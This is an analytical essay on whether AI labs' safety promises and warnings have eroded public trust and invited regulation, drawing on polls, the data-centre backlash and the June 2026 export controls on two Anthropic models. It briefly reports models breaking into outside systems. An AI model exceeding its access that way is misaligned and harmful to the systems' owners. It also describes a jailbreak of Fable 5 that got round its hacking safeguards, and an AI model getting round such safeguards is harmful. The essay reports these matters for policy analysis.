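AI changes so quickly that a company would be foolish never to revise its safety rules. A revision is reasonable if the company has learned something it could not have known when it made the promise. One example is Anthropic's discovery that its tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous.

Its other reasons are weaker. It knew in 2023 that rivals might be careless, and it wrote that their carelessness would not excuse its own. It also knew that the higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. It had promised to pause if it couldn't meet a safeguard, so being unable to meet one isn't a good reason to cancel the pause.

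Timing matters as well. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to stop training, and it explained why, so people could object or leave. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed rule in the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, when objections could no longer affect the release. If it had done so a month earlier, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint. Within a week of publishing the limit, xAI found an exception to it for a model well over the limit, and it had no new evidence to support the change.

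AI companies currently decide for themselves whether they may change their safety promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the labs' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six tests of good governance, including accountability. The ratings are one person's judgement, but Rost gives a fair example. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body had the power to object or demand an explanation.

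A notice period would help even without a new regulator. A lab could promise that any weaker rule would apply only to models whose training began at least six months after it announced the change. It could not then relax a rule for a model that was about to break it, and everyone who had relied on the old promise would have time to respond. Under version 3, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

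## Has public trust fallen because of the promises?

For the promises to hurt the companies that made them, the public must have lost trust partly because of those promises. But a lab can rewrite its safety policy without most people ever knowing it had one. Americans are much warier of AI than they were in 2021, though most of that change came by 2023, before most of the broken promises. The sharpest recent shifts, against data centres and among people under 30, probably have causes other than Altman's or Amodei's promises.

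### AI, the companies and the government

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. In those months ChatGPT spread around the world and the heads of three labs signed the statement on extinction, and either could have alarmed people.

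Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Over the same three years OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, much of the industry fought California's safety bill, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If broken promises were turning the general public against AI, this series should show some of that change.

Pollsters ask less often about trust in the companies themselves. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reported that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that it had slipped to 27% in May 2026. "Businesses" includes companies that only use AI, such as banks with chatbots, so the question measures trust in the labs only loosely. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than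 the GOP* (2026) found no overall change in two years on a closer question, which covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it.

| Question | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% |
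| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% (2024) | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 62% (2024) | 67% |

Pew finished its 2026 survey on companies and government on 23 February, the day before Anthropic dropped the pause, so the survey couldn't have measured any reaction to that.

Americans' distrust of AI is well documented. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents, and all five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends on the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

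Many Americans who want stricter rules on AI don't trust the people who would write them. Pew found that Americans have less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to handle it responsibly. In a late September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said neither party could do a good job on AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Other countries

The best comparisons across countries are older. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, reported in 2024 that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide, and from 50% to 35% in the United States. This is the clearest evidence that trust in the companies themselves has fallen, but the data end before OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, and well before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

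Views of the technology, by contrast, have improved in several countries. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, using Ipsos surveys, found that between 2022 and 2024 the share of people who thought AI products did more good than harm rose by ten percentage points in Germany and France, eight in Britain and four in the United States. It stood at 83% in China and 39% in the United States. The Chinese figure may not reflect enthusiasm, though. Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, suggests that many people in China adapt to the technology because they see it as unstoppable once the state has made it a priority.

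In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reported that people trusted the companies that make AI even less than AI itself. That fits the idea that the companies have a trust problem separate from their product, but it doesn't show whether people distrust them for breaking promises or for being large technology companies.

### More use, little more affection

The share of Americans who use AI at least weekly rose seven points between December 2025 and early October, to 56%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). About a third of people with an unfavourable view of AI still use it.

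People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, party, education and several other factors.

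If using AI made people like it, the growth in use should have improved opinion by now. Perhaps optimists are quicker to try it, or perhaps something else has been pushing opinion down at the same time. Labs can therefore lose people's goodwill but keep them as customers, so the damage is more likely to come from voters and planning meetings than from cancelled subscriptions.

### From 42% to 75% against data centres

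The best-known figures on data centres come from surveys by the polling firm Embold Research, published by Heatmap Pro, part of the energy news site Heatmap. In the first, in 2025, 43% of respondents said they would support a data centre near their home and 42% said they would oppose it. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reported that opposition had reached 71% nine months later. In August 2026 it was 75%, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) explains that for that survey Embold polled 2,045 registered voters by text message, so "voters" would have been more accurate than "Americans" in the headlines.

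Other pollsters agree that opposition to data centres is rising but differ on how high it is. Annenberg found that it rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. In another survey, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Both surveys had far more undecided or neutral respondents than Heatmap's first poll, which probably explains some of the difference in levels. Gallup found 71% opposed in May, compared with the 63% who opposed nuclear power plants at their least popular, in 2001 (Pluribus News).

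A rise of 12 points or more in a few months, in several polls with different wording, is a real change. Anthropic planned to warn about the hostility in its prospectus, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

Data centres are the best evidence that people are bearing AI's costs before they see its benefits. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) argues that people might have accepted higher power bills if they could see what AI was doing for them. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, forecasters expect household electricity rates to rise by up to 25% by 2030. Gradient Flow adds that environmentalists defend solar farms and workers defend car factories, while the main defenders of data centres are utilities, developers and AI companies.

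However, most opponents have not yet experienced the costs first-hand. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of them know of a data centre near their home. Some may still be paying more for electricity, because a data centre can raise bills for everyone on the same grid. But many must be reacting to costs they expect, or to what they have heard about other towns.

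### What opponents say

The reasons people give depend on how a pollster asks, because a list of possible worries reminds people of some they might not have raised themselves. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their views, 18% mentioned water, 18% energy use and 15% higher bills. In a December 2025 survey that listed possible worries, 65% were "very concerned" about energy prices, 55% about the reliability of the grid and 51% about water, land and other local resources (Change Research, 2026).

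Researchers at Harvard and MIT doubted that electricity bills were the main cause of concern about data centers. In April, Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) described their poll, which found that people cared more about how such a large project might change their community. More people supported the projects than opposed them, 40% to 32%, though opinion was changing quickly by then. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives the same explanation.

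None of the common answers is about a promise that an AI company failed to keep. The growth promise has held up fairly well in medical research, where the builders have promised most. Of the thirteen areas Annenberg asked about, it was the only one where more people expected AI to help than to do harm, by 57% to 16%. Many Americans seem to believe in the promised cures but still don't want the building.

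Annenberg's survey also suggests that opposition to data centres doesn't simply reflect attitudes to AI. Local opposition rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Frequent users of AI opposed a local data centre almost as often as people who never used it.

The promises may affect trust indirectly. When companies offer to pay for grid upgrades or protect household bills, residents often answer "I don't believe them", according to Gradient Flow. In Wisconsin, the electronics maker Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs in return for public support and delivered closer to 1,000. People there judge a new developer partly by Foxconn's record, so Foxconn's broken promise harms companies that didn't make it.

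### What Coxon's resignation changed

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the obvious test of what happens when someone is taken at their word. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned in his post that "the world is in peril" and drew about 1 million views in the first 48 hours. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected these figures. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so the number of readers was certainly smaller.

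The message had hardly changed since 2024, so it alone can't explain a response sixteen times as large. Two other things had changed. Coxon's colleagues publicly backed him, including Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called his account "broadly accurate". Opinion had also turned against data centres that spring, so many readers already had a reason to dislike the industry. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

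Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems to them and the more they repeat it, so it keeps spreading. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

A Quinnipiac poll that month found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, Roser reports. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Both figures are high, but without earlier polls that asked the same questions, we can't tell whether Coxon raised them.

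Navigator asked the same question twice and found that opinion of AI had improved, the opposite of what the petard argument predicts. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By 1 to 5 October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. If the September interviews came before Coxon's post, opinion improved slightly despite a month of alarming news. If they came after it, the alarm may have faded within weeks. Much of the improvement came from Republicans, whose net rating of AI rose 16 points around the time President Trump hosted technology executives at an AI summit.

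In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This counts against the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract the public from discrimination and deepfakes, at least as an account of how ordinary readers react.

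But concern doesn't always lead to action. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness to act where environmental harm scored 100, human extinction scored 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may be why people fill a town hall over a proposed data centre but not over an essay about superintelligence. Neither experiment tested warnings from the head of an AI company, which matter most here.

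### Do people punish hypocrisy?

In the laboratory, promises can reduce trust in a company when its conduct contradicts them. *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports three experiments in which people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. In the first, people saw more hypocrisy when the company made the statement before the bad conduct than after it, and the contradiction could leave the company worse off than if it had made no statement. Seeing hypocrisy made people doubt the company's responsibility and like the company less. In the third experiment, the company reduced the damage by preparing people for news that might contradict its statement.

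Anthropic's promise to pause fits the more damaging order, because the company made it long before dropping it. Calling its new safety goals non-binding may work a little like the preparation in the third experiment, because readers who know the goals are non-binding will be less shocked if Anthropic misses one.

The difficulty is getting from the laboratory to the public. The participants read the promise and the contradiction together, whereas most Americans know little about either. In October 2026, 65% of them were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei, even after the Pentagon dispute, Coxon's resignation and the first essay on pacing. Musk and Zuckerberg are much better known and have promised much less on safety. Navigator's figures allow a rough comparison:

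| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 36% | 56% | 61% |
| Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Altman | 13% | 22% | 63% |
| Amodei | 6% | 12% | 67% |

The last column is nearly the same for all four leaders. If people judged them mainly by their safety promises, Amodei's record should have made his figure clearly higher or lower than the others. The comparison is crude, because the few people who know of Amodei are unusual and many people's views of Musk are about politics. Still, we would expect this pattern if people dislike technology bosses in general.

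The same figures show no sign that the public rewarded Amodei for standing up to the Pentagon, though investors and customers seem to have rewarded his company. Morning Consult may have better evidence. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) draws on surveys in more than 40 countries that ask whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". But Anthropic dropped its pause and defied the Pentagon within days of each other, so the effects would be hard to separate even with a daily survey. If the first decision reduced trust and the second restored it, measured trust might barely change.

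### What goes with wanting AI slowed down

The AIMS survey (short for Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used it to work out which beliefs go with support for slowing AI development. They scored each person from 1 to 7 on several scales:

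- *Perceived risk*: whether AI will harm them, other Americans or future generations, or cause human extinction.
- *Trust in AI companies*: whether they trust the companies, think the creators of large language models put "safety over profits", and think the creators of an AI can control it.
- *Trust in AI* itself and *trust in government*, each with its own set of questions.
- *Support for slowing down*: whether they favour campaigns and regulation that would slow AI development.

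They then estimated how much each belief mattered, holding constant the other beliefs and factors such as age, sex, income and politics. Perceived risk mattered most. Between two otherwise similar people, the one who scores 1.6 points higher on risk, the typical spread between respondents, supports slowing AI by about 0.8 points more. The one who trusts AI companies about 1.8 points less, also the typical spread, supports it by only about 0.2 points more.

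Part of this difference comes from the method, since people who distrust the companies also tend to see more risk. When the researchers left risk out of the calculation, the gap linked to trust in companies doubled to about 0.4 points, which is still much smaller than the gap linked to risk.

This suggests that AI companies may build more support for slowing AI down by persuading people it is risky than by losing their trust. But respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't prove that either seeing AI as risky or distrusting the companies caused that support. People who already wanted AI stopped may have been readier to believe it was risky.

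Two survey results suggest that the promises are not the main cause of distrust. First, Americans already leaned towards disbelieving the safety promise in the summer of 2023, before the labs had broken most of their commitments. Their average answer to the question about safety and profits was 3.2, where 1 meant "no", 4 "not sure" and 7 "yes". Second, they rated extinction the least likely of the four risks and were more worried about harm to future generations in general.

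By contrast, people who trusted the government more were more willing to slow AI down, presumably because they thought the government would do it competently. If confidence in regulators keeps falling, distrust of the labs may not lead to support for regulation as easily as the petard argument assumes.

### Jobs, bills, old grudges and party loyalty

Worry about jobs best explains the age pattern. Since 2023, the share of Americans under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it has fallen from 59% to 47%. Both groups have had the same three years to hear the labs' promises, so the promises can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Young people have more reason to worry about finding a first job. Gallup found that in one year the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from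 62% to 75%, and their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%.

But this cause isn't fully separate from what the builders said. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May 2025, between Gallup's two surveys. Some young people have struggled to find work and some have heard him explain why they will, and polling can't easily separate the effects of the two. The New Republic notes that 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. On this question, the public has believed the most pessimistic builders over the optimistic experts.

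Power bills became a national worry before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents were worried that electricity rates would rise. Worry about bills fits the timing of the turn against data centres better than any safety promise does, but it fits the Harvard and MIT findings less well. The labs' biggest broken commitments had no obvious connection with towns and zoning.

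*Distrust left over from social media* is harder to measure, but there is some evidence of it in the Annenberg survey, where people expected AI to do the most damage to personal privacy and data security, followed by children's safety online. Those were common complaints about Facebook and its rivals long before ChatGPT. Resentment of the industry's political power may have the same source. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reported that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. If most of this distrust is inherited, people would initially distrust even a new lab with a spotless record.

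*Party loyalty* explains some large shifts that cancel out in the totals. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in AI companies rose from 59% to 65%, while the share of Republicans fell from 60% to 53%. The share who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. In January 2025, a Republican president who favoured the industry had replaced a Democrat. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split between the parties' views of AI companies, which were almost the same in 2024.

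Party loyalty can't fully explain attitudes to AI. In June, 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Annenberg found that 54% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Some may like the president's AI policy but still not want a data centre nearby.

### How a study could separate the causes

Most of these polls sample different people each time. A better study would follow the same people, so that researchers could see who changed their mind and what had happened to them in between. The researchers would also ask which promises people remembered before mentioning any company, because someone who has never heard of the pause can't be angry with Anthropic for dropping it.

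Each cause then needs its own comparison:

- For power bills, compare places where data centres have raised rates with similar places where they haven't. People in both will have heard the same national promises.
- For jobs, compare people of the same age whose work is more and less exposed to AI.
- For social media, measure how much people trusted Facebook or Google before asking about the labs, and see how much distrust is left to explain.
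- For party loyalty, look for changes that happen in both parties at once, because a signal from the president should move them apart.

To test the effect of the promises themselves, researchers should extend the survey experiment suggested earlier, which shows a lab's old promises to only some people. Half of each group should read that the lab acted carefully and half that it acted carelessly. Researchers could then see whether careless conduct reduces trust more among people who saw the promises. To have a good chance of detecting an extra drop of five percentage points, they would need roughly 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all. That is several times the size of any of the American polls described here, though not much larger than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

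Researchers should run the experiment for both Anthropic and Meta, and ask the same people again a month later, because anger at a text they have just read may not last. They should ask about both trust in the company and support for new rules, since a person can think a lab is dishonest and still not want the government in charge of it.

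## Have AI companies lost freedom from regulation?

In early June 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would let the US government block unsafe AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing powers to restrict two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government had never before limited the release of a frontier model, so if a company's warnings can reduce its freedom from regulation, the effect should be easiest to see here.

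### What Amodei asked for

Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make labs disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have missed them. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own scaling policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work.

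Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in April because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. An approved outside body would test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

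He asked for lighter regulation of products AI might create. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he feared that a surge in AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. He wanted regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some tests on animals and patients. His promise of rapid medical progress depends at least as much on regulators agreeing to this as on better models.

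### The order that came first

The Trump administration had begun by scrapping government review. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring labs to share safety test results before they released powerful models. In June 2025 the administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

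Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how Anthropic's Mythos model changed this. By early May 2026, officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 120 companies instead of 50. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let the renamed testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, see their new models early. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

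Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
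2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and a separate clause specifies that the order does not authorize a mandatory licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), still considered the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

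### From launch to shutdown in four days

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the first week from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides.

- *Tuesday 9 June.* Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking or biological weapons.
- *Thursday 11 June.* Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, meaning a way to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon had already told Anthropic. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every lab's best models worried him.
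- *Friday 12 June.* The administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreigner use either model. By 10 pm it had taken both offline.
- *Tuesday 16 June.* Anthropic's technical staff had gone to Washington over the weekend, but the talks ended without a deal.
- *Wednesday 17 June.* Trump and Amodei attended the same meeting at the G7 summit in France. Altman sat beside the president, and Amodei sat across the room.

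The order covered only foreigners. But under American export rules, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it, so Anthropic's foreign employees would have needed a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting everyone off.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

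### How serious was the jailbreak?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers, including some from the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no lab could prevent every narrow jailbreak.

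Officials gave a different account. One said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

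Most outside experts sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from the people defending computer systems. Asking such a model to repair code is an ordinary use, and a safeguard that blocked all such requests would make the model useless to defenders.

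Anthropic's behavior is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that officials complained the company had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic said it had explicit government approval to release Fable. The complaint looks weak in one respect, because the voluntary process may not have been ready to follow when Anthropic released Fable. Trump had given his agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it, and the release came a week after he signed the order.

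### A power to block models, but not the one he wanted

Anthropic repeated in its statement that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it objected to how the government had done so. The government's approach differed greatly from Amodei's proposal.

| | Amodei's proposal | The June controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | A new law written for AI | Existing export-control powers |
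| **Evidence** | Tests by an approved outside body | A report from another company |
| **Models covered** | Every lab's largest models | Two models from one lab |
| **Reasons** | Unacceptable risk in one of four named areas | National security, with no details in the letter |

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design export controls for models that customers use over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic negotiated, so no judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

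Still, Anthropic had long asked the government to stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China, and Amodei compared AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons in his June essay. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, argues that such claims encourage the state to shut foreigners out and to license American AI. This argument is broader than the usual complaint about predictions of doom, because even a lab that never mentioned extinction could lose its freedom by insisting that AI will decide which country dominates the world.

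### Did the warnings cause the crackdown?

The best evidence that AI companies lost freedom from regulation because of their own warnings is the unnamed official's remark to Politico, quoted earlier by the Washington Examiner, that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. The remark shows that at least one official connected the warnings with the controls. But the people who made the decision may have had other reasons, and the official may have been defending it after the fact.

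The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 also suggests that the warnings mattered. If Anthropic was right, anyone could get the same results from that model without a jailbreak, yet the government left it alone. Anthropic had spent two months telling people that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the public, and that safeguards made Fable safe enough to release. Even a small hole in those safeguards would alarm anyone who believed this. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that Anthropic invited scrutiny by "loudly flagging" what Mythos could do.

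But the government did not have to take Anthropic's word for this, because NSA staff could see what Mythos did. According to Platformer, the agency was already using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

The NSA had also been asking for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had told the government about 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm at the government's request. Albergotti reported that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the controls, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Officials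 therefore seem to have been considering controls already when Jassy called Bessent.

Personal relations probably affected how the government acted. "They screwed us," an official told Axios, adding that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now regretted it. Another source said that the two sides "speak in different languages". According to a third comment, officials want a company to make them feel "safe, secure and happy", so its manners may matter nearly as much to them as its test results.

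The two months of reconciliation beforehand count against the obvious political explanation, that the administration was taking revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had met Amodei on 17 April, which Axios described as a sign of better relations in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had a reputation for being "the more reasonable actor" than Hegseth, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. Hegseth, however, welcomed the result, posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*.

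OpenAI's case helps to separate these explanations. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The Washington Examiner piece called this an export control, but Wingrove and Metz describe a request. OpenAI had much better relations with Trump than Anthropic did, so the administration's wariness of powerful models went beyond a grudge against Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request and a few weeks of limited release, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline.

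The government therefore seems to have wanted control mainly because of the models' abilities, and to have acted so roughly mainly because of bad relations. The warnings probably made a minor jailbreak sound worse, but some restriction was likely even without them. OpenAI's case is not fully independent evidence, however, because it came two weeks after Anthropic's, and officials who had already restricted one lab may have found it easier to restrict another.

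In his June essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and called public concern about the risks "democratic accountability working as it should". In his view, a company that warns people and then faces more regulation has succeeded rather than been punished. The June controls were a poor example of this, because hardly anyone outside the government could see the evidence behind them.

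### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic got its models back online partly by promising to work more closely with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company would give federal officials frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to their concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. That scale might have prevented the dispute, because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in the safeguards was.

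It is unclear how far these promises bind Anthropic. *Fable 6*, a LessWrong post, predicts that they will apply only to releases that pose a plausible risk. The executive order does not make the review compulsory, but a lab that has seen its rival's best product become unavailable in one evening will think carefully before refusing. Critics cited by the Internet Governance Project say that the system is voluntary in name only, that the tests are secret, and that companies cannot appeal.

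Foreign customers also learned that it is risky to rely only on American models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The consultancy Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. If the interruptions continue, American labs could lose sales abroad even when their own government is satisfied with their models. Leicht told Axios that, for now, no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

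### A promise made at the White House

The next big step left the labs much freer. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

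1. Controls that monitor what a model can do during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Banks and other large companies have similar arrangements for financial risk. These arrangements can work well if the auditor is willing to report bad news and somebody has the power to act on it. Under the Accord, the company's own board has that power. The signatories accepted that Congress might later write the measures into law, but for now a company that ignored them would not break any rule. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

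Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the objection in Newsweek's commentary that morality is a strange thing to rely on in corporate boardrooms.

The Accord came after months of disclosures that labs' models had broken into outside systems, and its first layer covers that problem. This fits the idea that restrictions follow incidents more than speeches. It also shows that a run of incidents had few federal consequences for the labs. Two models were taken off the market in June over a jailbreak that had led to no known harm, while a series of actual break-ins led only to a promise in September.

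### Towns that won't approve a data centre

Local governments can restrict AI companies without any new law about AI. A data-centre moratorium stops new approvals for a set period, usually so officials can write rules on land, water and power. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project.

A moratorium delays the computing capacity that a lab needs or sends the developer to another town. The lab can still train and sell models. One town can do little to a company with sites across the country, but many towns acting at once could make it miss deadlines and pay more for power. For a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, those delays and costs could matter more than a fine under California's SB 53.

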